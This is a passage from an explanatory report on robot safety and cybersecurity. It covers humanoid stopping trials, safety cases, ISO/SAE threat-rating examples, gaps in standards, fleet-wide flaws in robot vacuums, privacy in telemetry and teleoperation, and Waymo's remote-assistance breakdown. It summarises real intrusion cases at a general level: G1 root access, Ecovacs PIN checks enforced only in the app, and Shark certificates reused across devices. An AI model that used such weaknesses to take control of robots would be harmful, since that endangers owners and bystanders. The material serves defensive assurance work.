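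The certified part of the chain ends at the robot. The G1's computer is ordinary hardware, and nobody has established how often its balancing software fails. Security is just as serious a problem, although Ding and colleagues don't discuss it. Laflamme gained root access to the computer that runs a G1's motors, and an intruder with that access could probably make the robot ignore a stop message.

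The robot was also slow to stop, taking 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, partly because a humanoid with one foot in the air has to finish its step or risk falling. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, but that fits the measured radio delay. With the watchdog's 192 milliseconds instead, their figures add up to 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell.

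The team also cut communication with the robot in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one out of five such stops would still have a 7% chance of staying upright in all 12 (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

Until engineers can certify the robot's own part of the chain, the sensible precautions are physical. People should stay out of reach of a falling robot, and the robot should walk slowly enough to stop within a step. A support frame could catch a robot that works in one place. Cutting the power should remain possible as a last resort, because a falling humanoid may be less dangerous than one under an intruder's control.

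Makers also have to decide who may stop a robot. Anyone standing next to it should be able to press its stop button without a password, but the robot should check who sent a stop command over a network. An operator using a wireless control panel may stop the wrong machine. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard therefore has rules for pairing a panel with its robot, identifying which robot it controls and detecting a lost signal.

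Many robots move only while they keep receiving valid messages, so an attacker who blocks the signal can halt them but can't keep them running. Stopping is usually the right choice indoors, but a robotaxi also has to find a safe place to stop.

Restarting needs stricter rules than stopping. In the G1 cell, the robot stays still until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed the restart. The standard also gives local control priority over remote control, which protects a technician inside the cell from a distant colleague's commands. Even a proper restart can go wrong, because the robot may have stopped with an object only partly gripped. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failure can leave a robot in a state where its original plan no longer works. The robot should therefore check what it is holding and where it is standing before it moves again.

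## How does anyone show that a robot is safe and secure enough?

No test can show that a robot will never hurt anyone, but a company can look for the ways its robot could cause harm, reduce each risk, and present evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers call this work assurance. Its main product is a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Security engineers write a similar document called a cybersecurity case. ISO/SAE (2021) define it as an argument that risks "are not unreasonable", so a company still has to decide how much risk is reasonable and defend that decision.

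### Assuring a warehouse fleet

In a hypothetical warehouse, 200 wheeled robots carry shelves. Each has a laser scanner and a separate safety controller that stops the robot when a person comes too close. A fleet-management server assigns journeys, stores the map and can resize the zone that each scanner monitors for people.

The company starts by defining the permitted use, because every later claim depends on it. Here the robots carry up to 500 kg at up to 1.5 metres per second, on a dry, flat floor, in a building closed to the public. A braking test on that floor does not show how well the robots would brake in a wet loading bay.

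Next, the company lists the hazards, such as that a robot might hit a worker, crush someone against a rack, drop its load or block a fire exit. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) analyzes the hazards of a similar site, a parcel depot where a central computer sends paths to vehicles moving at up to 15 mph (24 km/h). It derives safety goals from them and gives each goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the engineering must be. At a site like this, the company also has to list security threats, because an intruder who got into the central computer could command every vehicle.

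Each hazard and threat should lead to a testable requirement, such as "The robot must stop before it reaches a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, whatever the server commands." "The robot must be safe" is too vague to test. For the stopping requirement, the company would test braking with full loads and worn wheels, and have security testers take over a copy of the server and send hostile commands.

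Those testers should look at maintenance functions early. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven involved a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, while only four involved an attack on a cryptographic calculation. The sample is small and selective, but the robot break-ins described earlier fit the same pattern.

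The safety case then links each claim to its evidence and states the assumptions. Once the robots are in use, the company monitors near misses, unexplained stops and newly reported flaws. It reviews the case again when an assumption fails or the software changes.

### Rating the threats

ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle-security standard, includes a method for ranking threats called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The method also works in a warehouse if analysts consider workers instead of road users. Analysts list what an attacker might alter, stop or copy. They describe the harm that could result and trace the routes an attacker could take. They then rate the harm to safety, finances, operations and privacy, and the feasibility of each route. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*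 (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's example matrix.

| Harm | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility. One of its example methods adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. As Breier and Hou explain, a total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

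Suppose an attacker can reach the warehouse server with a stolen password. The attack takes up to a week (1 point) and requires a proficient attacker (3) with restricted knowledge (3). The opportunity is easy (1), and standard equipment is enough (0). The total is 8, which is low enough for the attack's feasibility to be rated high.

The company then requires staff to log in with physical security keys and moves the server to a separate network. An attacker now needs up to a month (4), expert skill (6), restricted knowledge (3), a moderate opportunity (4) and standard equipment (0), for a total of 17, or medium. The company also changes the robots so that only a technician standing next to one can alter its person-detection zone. That attack takes up to a month (4), expert skill (6), confidential knowledge (7), a difficult opportunity (10) and standard equipment (0), for a total of 27, or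 very low.

The ratings in the next table are illustrative. They apply to robots that already reject any update the maker hasn't signed, so the server cannot replace their software.

| What the compromised server does | Before treatment | Treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the person-detection zones, so robots hit workers | Severe, high: 5 | Zone changes only at the robot | Severe, very low: 2 |
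| Parks robots across fire exits | Severe, high: 5 | Steel posts keep robots off the exits; server protection | Moderate, medium: 2 |
| Stops all 200 robots | Major, high: 4 | Server protection | Major, medium: 3 |
| Copies the robots' camera images | Moderate, high: 3 | Images no longer leave the robots | Risk avoided |

The standard allows a company to avoid, reduce, share or retain a risk. The highest remaining risk value here is 3, for a halt of the whole fleet. The company can share the financial loss through insurance and retain the rest of the risk, perhaps keeping enough hand trolleys for urgent orders. It should record its reasons and check from time to time that they still hold.

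The value of 2 for the detection zones is the lowest the matrix allows for severe harm. It would be the same for one robot or 200, because "severe" is already the top rating, so the company should write the number of machines at risk beside each value.

The values are also less precise than they look. If analysts decide that an attacker would need five weeks instead of four to break into the protected server, the time score jumps from 4 to 17. The total rises to 30, and the risk of a fleet halt falls from 3 to 1. Considering a different attacker can also raise a risk value. A dishonest technician has an easy opportunity to change a robot's detection zone, so the total falls from 27 to 18 and the risk rises from 2 to 4, though only for the robots that the technician can reach.

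Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in real cases. One attack on a chip's start-up checks could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker and on what researchers had already published. Another of the standard's methods bases the rating only on whether the attacker works over a network or needs physical access. Under that method, the feasibility of attacking the warehouse server would be rated high both before and after treatment, so the security keys would appear to make no difference.

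Marques and colleagues used their own method to rate a Bluetooth attack on a car's headlamps and got a 3, while the standard's worked example gives a 4. They suggest that their rating may be more realistic, but they have no data on real attacks to support this. Research papers can't supply such data either, since Liu and colleagues warn that the number of studies on an attack reflects researchers' interest, not how likely the attack is.

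*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which applies the method to energy storage systems, avoids the problem by treating every threat according to its harm alone, without rating feasibility. This is cautious, but it gives a company with limited money less help in choosing what to fix first. The study also shows how much work remains after a TARA, since its 37 threats led to 24 security goals, and only 11 of those goals led to network rules.

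A TARA is therefore more useful for exposing assumptions than for measuring risk. One planned improvement would let a customer tell a supplier how hard an attack must be once the protections are in place. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, calls this targeted attack feasibility. The document that would introduce it was still a draft in July 2026 (ISO/SAE, 2026).

### What each standard covers

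No single standard covers the whole assurance process for a robot with a learned model and a network connection. A later section discusses the legal force of the existing standards.

| Standard | Contribution | Main omissions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Design, limits and stops for industrial robots | Places open to the public; hazards of robots that travel | Published February 2025 |
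| ISO 25785-1 | Safety of industrial robots that must balance | Public places; robots that a person drives remotely | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial networks and control systems | Safe speeds, forces and distances | Published in parts, with different dates |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Harm without a fault; attackers | 2018 edition, with a third in draft |
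| ISO 21448 | Performance limits and foreseeable misuse of vehicle functions | Component faults; attackers | Published 2022 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vehicle security from design to disposal | External systems, such as servers | Published August 2021 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data, training and testing of AI in vehicles | A general pass mark for models | Published December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Topics that a safety case must address | A general pass mark for safety | Third edition, March 2023 |

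Existing standards leave a partial gap for the warehouse robots. The second part of ISO 10218 excludes the hazards of movement when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. A separate standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, was still a working draft in June 2026, according to ISO. An existing standard, ISO 3691-4, covers driverless industrial trucks, so the company would first have to establish whether its robots count as trucks.

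Balancing robots have had even less guidance. When BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for ISO 25785-1, no ISO safety standard for such robots in industry existed or was in development. The ISO draft covers legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, but excludes those whose speed and direction only an operator controls. That could leave out some teleoperated humanoids now in use. A second part, on integrating the robots into a workplace, has yet to follow.

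ISO limits the cybersecurity requirements in ISO 10218 to what affects the robot's safety, so they don't cover a thief who copies video without changing the robot's movements. IEC 62443 covers security more broadly. Engineers using it divide a site into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control every link, or conduit, between zones. The warehouse could put its robots, fleet server and office computers in three zones and allow only journey commands to pass from the server to the robots. The standard's security levels range from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Its parts differ in age, and *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* cites one from 2013 and another from 2024.

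For vehicles, the kind of failure determines which standard applies. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* notes that ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. If a car's software works as designed but mistakes a crouching child for part of a scooter, ISO 21448 applies instead. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. Meeting one standard doesn't satisfy another. For example, Breier and Hou report that researchers deliberately caused errors in processors certified to ISO 26262's highest safety level (ASIL D), even though these processors run each calculation twice to catch accidental faults.

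Revisions are slow. In June 2026, the software part of the third edition of ISO 26262 was out for comment by ISO members, while ISO still listed the part on production and operation as a working draft. Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the group responsible for the next vehicle-security standard, expected in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that work on it would begin in 2026 and take at least three years. He says the second edition will still leave out external systems and refer to other standards instead. This is a serious omission, because researchers have reached many customers' cars through the makers' servers.

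The last two standards in the table deal most directly with autonomy. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that Wooderson says is valid for three years and can be renewed once. UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL says it prescribes the topics a safety case must address. An assessor can therefore identify a missing topic, but two assessors may still disagree about whether the evidence on a covered topic is good enough.

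### How many safe hours are enough?

A company may want to show that its robots are safe by pointing to their record. Suppose injuries happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no injuries in n hours is then

e^(−λn).

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show a rate below one injury per million hours, the company therefore needs about three million hours without an injury. The 200 robots, working day and night, would need

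3,000,000 / (200 × 24) = 625 days.

If one injury occurs during that time, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

This approach is impractical for very reliable parts. The Siemens stopping system described in the previous section has a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Confirming that rate by observation would take about 408 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 233 years with a fleet of 200. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of switches and circuits. They can't do the same for a learned model, because it has no components that wear out at known rates.

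The formula also assumes that conditions don't change. A record from quiet months doesn't cover the Christmas rush, when more people work among the robots. And 200 robots with the same software are not 200 independent tests. If they all mishandle the same rare event, such as a power cut, the fleet may run for a year without anyone discovering the flaw.

The assumption of a constant rate does not hold against an intelligent attacker. G1 humanoids with vulnerable firmware could have run for thousands of hours without incident before Laflamme published his attack. An attacker looks for conditions that ordinary operation never produces, and may then use them against every robot on the same day.

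If expert security testers spend a month trying to change the detection zones from the server and fail, the company has some evidence for its time and expertise scores, at least against attackers with similar skills. For hardware, Breier and Hou propose giving a component no credit for resisting an attack until such evidence exists. The evidence becomes outdated when someone publishes a better attack. For example, a published method for breaking into the warehouse server could let a proficient attacker succeed in a day without inside knowledge. The total score would then fall from 17 to 7, and the risk of a fleet halt would return to 4.

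### After an update

Each update changes the system, so the record from earlier versions may no longer apply. If the company replaces its navigation model every 30 days, each version accumulates at most 144,000 hours. Even if no one is injured in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 21 per million hours, far above the target of one.

When part of the system changes, the company can trace which claims in the safety case depend on that part and gather new evidence only for those. A new navigation model needs new evidence on routes, blocked exits and near misses, but the braking tests remain valid if the safety controller, top speed and maximum load are the same. This is a practical reason to keep safety functions out of the software that changes most often.

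A robot's behaviour can also change without new software. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot may store records or skills in memory and use them later without any change to its model's weights. A company that reassesses its robots only after a software release would miss such changes. Gao and colleagues also separate releasing a model from activating it on a robot, which lets the company hold back a model that fails its checks.

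It could then activate the new model on ten robots for a week, a total of 1,680 hours. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours on average, the trial has an 81% chance of revealing it. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours, the chance is under 2%. A small trial catches common faults and limits the damage, but it can't show that serious accidents are rare.

The company also needs a way to return to the earlier model if the update goes wrong. Protection against downgrades may block that model, but the maker can sign it again under a new version number after checking that it doesn't bring back a security flaw.

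### Can anyone certify a learned model?

Some engineers try to certify only the simpler parts around a learned model, while others want evidence or guarantees about the model itself. Ding and colleagues at Siemens took the first approach in their humanoid cell, where a certified light curtain and safety controller determine when the robot must stop. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) gives a reason for caution about the second approach. It argues that neither code review nor ordinary safety assurance works for deep-learning components, so engineers have few ways to analyse the mistakes these components make.

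UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 give developers more room to argue from direct evidence about the model, such as its training data, test results and known weaknesses. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues want researchers to go further and develop mathematical guarantees for a robot's whole movement, which are still missing. Both teams also want protection while the robot is running, so they are not arguing for certifying the model alone.

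A calculation shows why containment is attractive. Suppose a person steps into the path of each warehouse robot once an hour, and the company will accept one collision per million hours. If the camera model alone must detect the person, it may miss one crossing in a million. Showing that takes about three million clean test crossings. Now suppose the laser scanner catches what the model misses. If the scanner fails once in 10,000 crossings and the model once in 100, independently of each other, the expected rate is

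1 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per hour.

Testing the two separately takes about 30,000 crossings for the scanner and 300 for the model. This saves testing only if the scanner and the model fail independently. A worker lying on the floor might be below the scanner's beam and also look unlike anyone in the model's training data, so both would miss the worker. The company would have to test such cases on purpose.

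Containment works best when a simple instrument can measure the danger. In the warehouse, measuring distance and speed is usually enough, and stopping is usually safe. But a robotaxi has to tell a child from a plastic bag, and braking hard for the bag could cause a crash behind it. No simple verified part can make that distinction, so the safety case has to include direct evidence about the model. The part that contains the model also needs testing against an adversary, because Bao and colleagues successfully attacked seven safety filters.

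The published safety argument for the Siemens cell can be checked in this way. Its main claim is that the humanoid comes to a balanced stop when a person enters or the radio link fails. The certified equipment ends at the robot, so the rest of the claim depends on trials. The robot stopped successfully in 12 trials after losing its connection, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure, and no number of such trials would cover a deliberate attack.

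Moving the light curtain farther out would leave room for the robot's slow stop. The case could then support a narrower claim, that people outside the curtain are safe as long as the G1 runs its present software and no intruder has gotten into it. An update to the balancing software would require new stopping trials.

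## Why can one flaw reach every robot in a fleet?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, and each has a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, the company can expect 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 failure a day. If they instead fail only when a shared server does, and the server has the same daily probability of failing, the average is still one robot failure a day, because all 1,000 fail together about once every 1,000 days.

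| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with more than five failures | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Likely worst day in ten years | about 6 robots | 1,000 robots |

Five spare robots would nearly always cover the independent faults, but they wouldn't help with the shared fault because they depend on the same server. This is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misdirects many machines at once.

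Real fleets have both kinds of fault. If a tenth of each robot's failure probability came from the server, about 0.9 robots would fail on an ordinary day instead of one, a difference nobody would notice. The whole fleet would fail about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years, so a few years of good service could not rule out a server fault. An attacker who found the fault could trigger it sooner.

Robots in a fleet share more than a server, and a flaw in anything they share can affect them all. Cloud permissions determine which account may command which robot, so one wrong rule can open every robot to unauthorized commands. Makers also reuse credentials, as Yarbo did with its mowers' root password. An update can reach every robot within days, whether it fixes a flaw or introduces one. Robots that run the same AI model may all misread the same printed patch, and rival brands may buy the same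 flawed networking software from one supplier. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech university institute CIIRC, notes that telemetry (the data a machine reports to its maker) and over-the-air updates are now standard for humanoids.

Home robots provide the best public evidence of how one flaw can reach a whole fleet, partly because a researcher can buy one cheaply and find a million others on the same cloud service.

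### DJI Romo: one owner's token

Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to other people's DJI vacuums in February 2026 because of a fault in cloud permissions. He had extracted the security token that proved he owned his Romo, and DJI's servers accepted it for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Other reports put the number at about 6,700.

The vacuums exchange messages with DJI through a broker, a server that forwards each message to the programs that have subscribed to it. DroneXL (2026) reports that the broker did not restrict which robots' messages a logged-in user could read. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026) describes vacuums around the world sending their serial numbers and the rooms they were cleaning, with a new message every three seconds. According to Android Authority, Azdoufal's tool also reached the company's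 power stations, so the fault affected more than one product.

TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* points out that these messages' encryption was intact. Encryption stops an outsider from reading a message on its way to the server, but it doesn't protect the message if the server then sends it to the wrong customer.

Azdoufal could steer the vacuums, watch and listen through them, and obtain floor plans. He told The Verge that he had tested the camera access with a friend, and IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, says he also watched a journalist's vacuum as it cleaned a living room. These demonstrations make the access credible, but they don't show that he drove thousands of strangers' vacuums.

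DJI said it had been working on a fix before the story appeared. According to AI CERTs, a certification business and a weak source, DJI patched its servers on 8 and 10 February. SlashGear reported that some problems remained afterwards, including a way to view video without the security PIN. DJI later paid Azdoufal $30,000 but did not make clear which finding the payment was for.

### Shark: one certificate for a whole region

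The Shark case was technically worse, because an intruder could run commands with root access. Each vacuum carried a digital certificate to identify itself to Amazon's cloud service, which Shark's maker, SharkNinja, uses to run its fleet. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that SharkNinja had never restricted each certificate to its own vacuum. An intruder with one vacuum's certificate could therefore command others in the same Amazon region, a group of data centres that serves part of the world.

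The researcher, who uses the name tokay0, watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of these devices, 673,816 (44%) sent replies indicating that they supported the command feature, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords*. He took control only of a second vacuum he had bought himself, and obtained its live camera picture. The count is good evidence of how far the flaw might have reached, but nobody has shown that it would have worked on all of those machines.

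*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes the security tester Edwin Shuttleworth, who calls this a failure of authorisation rather than authentication. Authorisation determines what a user or machine may do once the system has identified it. Amazon's service correctly recognised the certificate as genuine, but SharkNinja's rules allowed it to do far too much. The same diagnosis fits the DJI broker and the Unitree cloud service that gave out other owners' keys.

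Tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and SharkNinja acknowledged the report on 12 March. In July, the company promised a completion date by the 10th but missed that deadline. Tokay0 published details of the flaw on 13 July, according to CyberInsider. He lists it as patched on 20 July, and SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed" the problem. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

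SharkNinja fixed the flaw by changing cloud permissions, and owners didn't have to install anything, which makes the delay hard to excuse. The fix came after more than four months of private correspondence and one week after publication, though SharkNinja may have been close to finishing it anyway.

### Ecovacs: strangers in the living room

In May 2024, strangers took control of robot vacuums in people's homes. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports that Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, saw in his Ecovacs Deebot X2's app that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. He reset his password and restarted the robot, but almost at once it moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son.

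On the same day, an intruder in Los Angeles used an X2 to chase its owner's dog. Five days later, an Ecovacs robot in El Paso shouted slurs until its owner unplugged it. The total number of victims is unknown, and owners might never have noticed a quieter intruder.

Ecovacs told Swenson that the cause was probably credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. It said it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. Stolen passwords could explain how the intruders logged in, but a four-digit PIN should still have protected the camera and the controls. In December 2023 two researchers, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, had shown that only the phone app checked the PIN, so an attacker could skip the check by using other software.

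Swenson's account also doesn't fit the company's explanation well. Resetting the password should have locked out someone who had only the old one, unless Ecovacs left the intruder's session open. The most likely common cause is therefore reused passwords combined with a PIN check in the wrong place, though no public investigation has confirmed this.

Ecovacs said it had fixed the PIN flaw, but Giese considered the fix insufficient. The company also promised a security upgrade for the X2 in November 2024. In October 2024, *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Fell, 2024) described how ABC had secretly photographed a consenting owner through his X2 without entering the building. ABC thinks the Bluetooth flaw it demonstrated is unlikely to explain the May intrusions, because the homes were so far apart.

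More flaws became public the following year. GCVE's *CVE-2024-11147* (2025) records that Ecovacs mowers and vacuums had root passwords generated from their model and serial number, though an attacker needed another way into the robot before using the password. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes a similar weakness in the Wi-Fi key between vacuums and their base stations. The flaws in that advisory could have let an attacker send malicious updates. CISA lists corrected software for seven models or series, but not for the X2.

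In both cases, each robot appeared to have its own secret, but the whole fleet used the same formula to generate it. Serial numbers are a poor basis for a secret, as tokay0 illustrated by counting 1.5 million Shark vacuums in one day. A maker should generate each key at random.

### Who has permission to look?

A robot's maker or its staff may be able to see inside a home without hacking the robot. Ecovacs' privacy policy allowed it to collect maps of the home, voice recordings, photos and videos for research, and to keep recordings and images after the owner deleted them in the app, according to Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024).

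People may look at some of these images. CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you* reports that employees of Ecovacs' affiliates in China view pictures of objects the company's software can't recognise, if the owner gives permission. Ecovacs' policy says the robots blur areas where they detect a human body. The practice predates the current demand for AI training data. Techdirt reports that images connected with the vacuum maker iRobot went to Scale AI, where contract workers labelled them.

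The most detailed evidence on humanoids concerns the Unitree G1. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found that the robot reported its state to servers in China every 300 seconds, with no request for consent and no way to opt out. The study's summary says that the transmissions included audio and visual data, but the message it reproduces contains only battery readings, joint positions, temperatures and a list of running programs. The robot's microphones, camera and streaming software show that it could send audio and video, but they don't establish that it did.

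The amount of data also argues against continuous video. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another, about 0.21 megabytes in total. Video at a modest 1 megabit a second would have needed

1,000,000 × 600 / 8 = 75,000,000 bytes, or 75 megabytes.

Even compressed to 16 kilobits a second, ten minutes of speech would have needed 1.2 megabytes. The measurement covers only those ten minutes and two servers, so it can't rule out recordings sent at other times or through the robot's separate chat service. A caption in Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes the G1 as "quietly transmitting audio, video, and sensor data", which goes beyond this evidence. Recorded Future sells security intelligence, and Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot-security company.

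Unitree says it designs its robots for offline use by default, according to Pandaily. This could be true of a G1 that has never joined a network. But Mayoral-Vilches found that the reporting programs start automatically and connect within seconds, so the owner of a connected G1 has to block them at the firewall. Battery and motor data can help a maker find a failing part, and many owners might agree to share this data if asked.

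### A remote worker inside the robot

The American company 1X advertises human operators as a feature of its household humanoid, NEO. When NEO can't do a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee steers it with a virtual-reality headset. This is teleoperation, though some articles call it remote assistance. The employee sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

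1X has told customers much more about this access than Unitree told G1 owners about telemetry. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the owner has to schedule each session and then admit the operator by voice or phone. Lights at the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected. Owners can mark rooms that NEO may not enter, though it then can't clean them. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture, but SMARTmania points out that letters on the table would still be visible.

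Sources differ on what owners may refuse. Ynetnews' *NEO* says that early buyers must agree to let employees see inside their homes, while SMARTmania says that sharing data is optional. The two statements probably concern different things. An owner can decline to let 1X use recordings for training, but an operator needs to see the room to fold laundry. If an owner refuses all sessions, NEO can do only the chores it can handle alone, and 1X had not specified which those would be at launch, according to OODA Loop.

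Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a buyer consents to the company's privacy policy by placing an order. The *Privacy Policy* allows 1X to give information to authorities in response to lawful requests and to transfer it to a new owner in a sale or bankruptcy, so customers can't know who will hold the recordings later.

According to *1X NEO by 1X Technologies* on Robots in Life, an unofficial directory, basic behaviours run on the robot itself, but NEO has no fully local mode yet. 1X would have to confirm this. NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This limits what a careless or malicious operator could do if the robot itself enforces the rule, not just the operator's software.

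It also matters where the owner's approval is checked. If NEO's own computer rejects every operator the owner hasn't admitted, access to 1X's servers isn't enough to let an intruder connect. If only the app or the server checks, 1X would repeat the mistake behind the Ecovacs PIN across a fleet of robots that have hands.

### Keeping a fault small

Makers should start with per-device permissions, which let each robot publish only its own messages and each account command only the robots registered to it. A basic test needs only two accounts, each with its own robot, to check that the first account receives nothing from the second robot. DJI and SharkNinja could have found their faults with this test before selling any vacuums.

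Dividing the fleet limits how many robots a remaining fault can reach. Suppose the company with 1,000 delivery robots splits them into four groups of 250, each with its own server and credentials. If each server fails independently with a probability of 0.001 a day, some group will fail about every 250 days, whereas the whole fleet would fail about every 1,000 days on a single server. Failures are more frequent, but most affect only 250 robots, and the chance that all four groups fail on the same day is one in a trillion. The split doesn't protect against a flaw in software that all four groups run. Amazon's regions gave Shark owners some of this protection, since a certificate from one region didn't work in another, but a single region still contained more than a million serial numbers.

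Staged updates apply the same idea over time. The company might update 10 robots, then 90 more, and then the remaining 900. If a faulty update disables 5% of the robots that install it, the first ten have a 40% chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the first hundred have a 99.4% chance. If the company stopped after the first hundred, it would lose about five robots instead of 50. The early groups should include different sites and hardware versions, or a fault that affects only older robots may go unnoticed.

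Staging can't catch a fault that appears on a particular date, or malware that stays inactive until every robot has installed it. It also delays urgent security fixes. When attackers already know about a flaw, leaving 900 robots unpatched for a week may be more dangerous than a bad update, so the company should shorten the stages to hours.

Each robot should keep its last working software in separate storage and restore it automatically if an update fails its start-up checks. It can't rely on the cloud for this, because the bad update may have broken its connection. Changes to cloud permissions also need staging and rollback because, although a server-side correction like SharkNinja's protects everyone immediately, a mistaken rule could lock out every owner just as quickly.

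Limiting how many robots can receive commands in a short time gives staff time to react to an intruder. If a gateway passes movement commands to at most 20 robots a minute, and staff notice the intrusion after five minutes, the intruder has reached at most 100 robots instead of all 1,000 in the fleet. The gateway has to be separate from the fleet server, or an intruder on the server could remove the limit.

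Emergency stops are harder to limit because staff may need to halt a whole warehouse at once. But stopping a whole fleet on public roads creates its own dangers, as the robotaxi stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco showed.

Finally, a robot should keep working safely when the cloud is unavailable. Makers route commands through their servers partly because owners expect to use the app away from home, according to a Verge passage quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026). That is a good reason to offer a cloud connection, but a vacuum doesn't need one to follow a stored schedule or respond to its buttons. Delivery robot operators also need a manual alternative, and Recorded Future sensibly advises companies to work out the cost of withdrawing a fleet before they have to do it.

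Local operation also limits the maker's power over a product it has already sold. In a post shared by corbet, one owner says a manufacturer remotely disabled his vacuum because he had blocked its data collection. His account is unconfirmed, but a maker that can remotely disable one vacuum can probably disable them all. But like Oslo's VDL bus, a robot kept offline doesn't receive remote security fixes. An owner can test how much a robot depends on its maker by unplugging the router and pressing the start button.

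## What have robotaxi failures shown about remote supervision?

Robotaxis depend on remote assistance when their software can't decide what to do. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, this arrangement failed for many cars at once, and they blocked traffic. Reports do not describe either stoppage as an attack.

### San Francisco: more requests than staff could answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car stands still until the answer arrives. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early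 in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) describes this failure in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for remote help rose well above their usual level and responses slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to its depots.

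Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. That total may include cars that waited five minutes for an answer before driving on, so it doesn't show how many crossings went smoothly.

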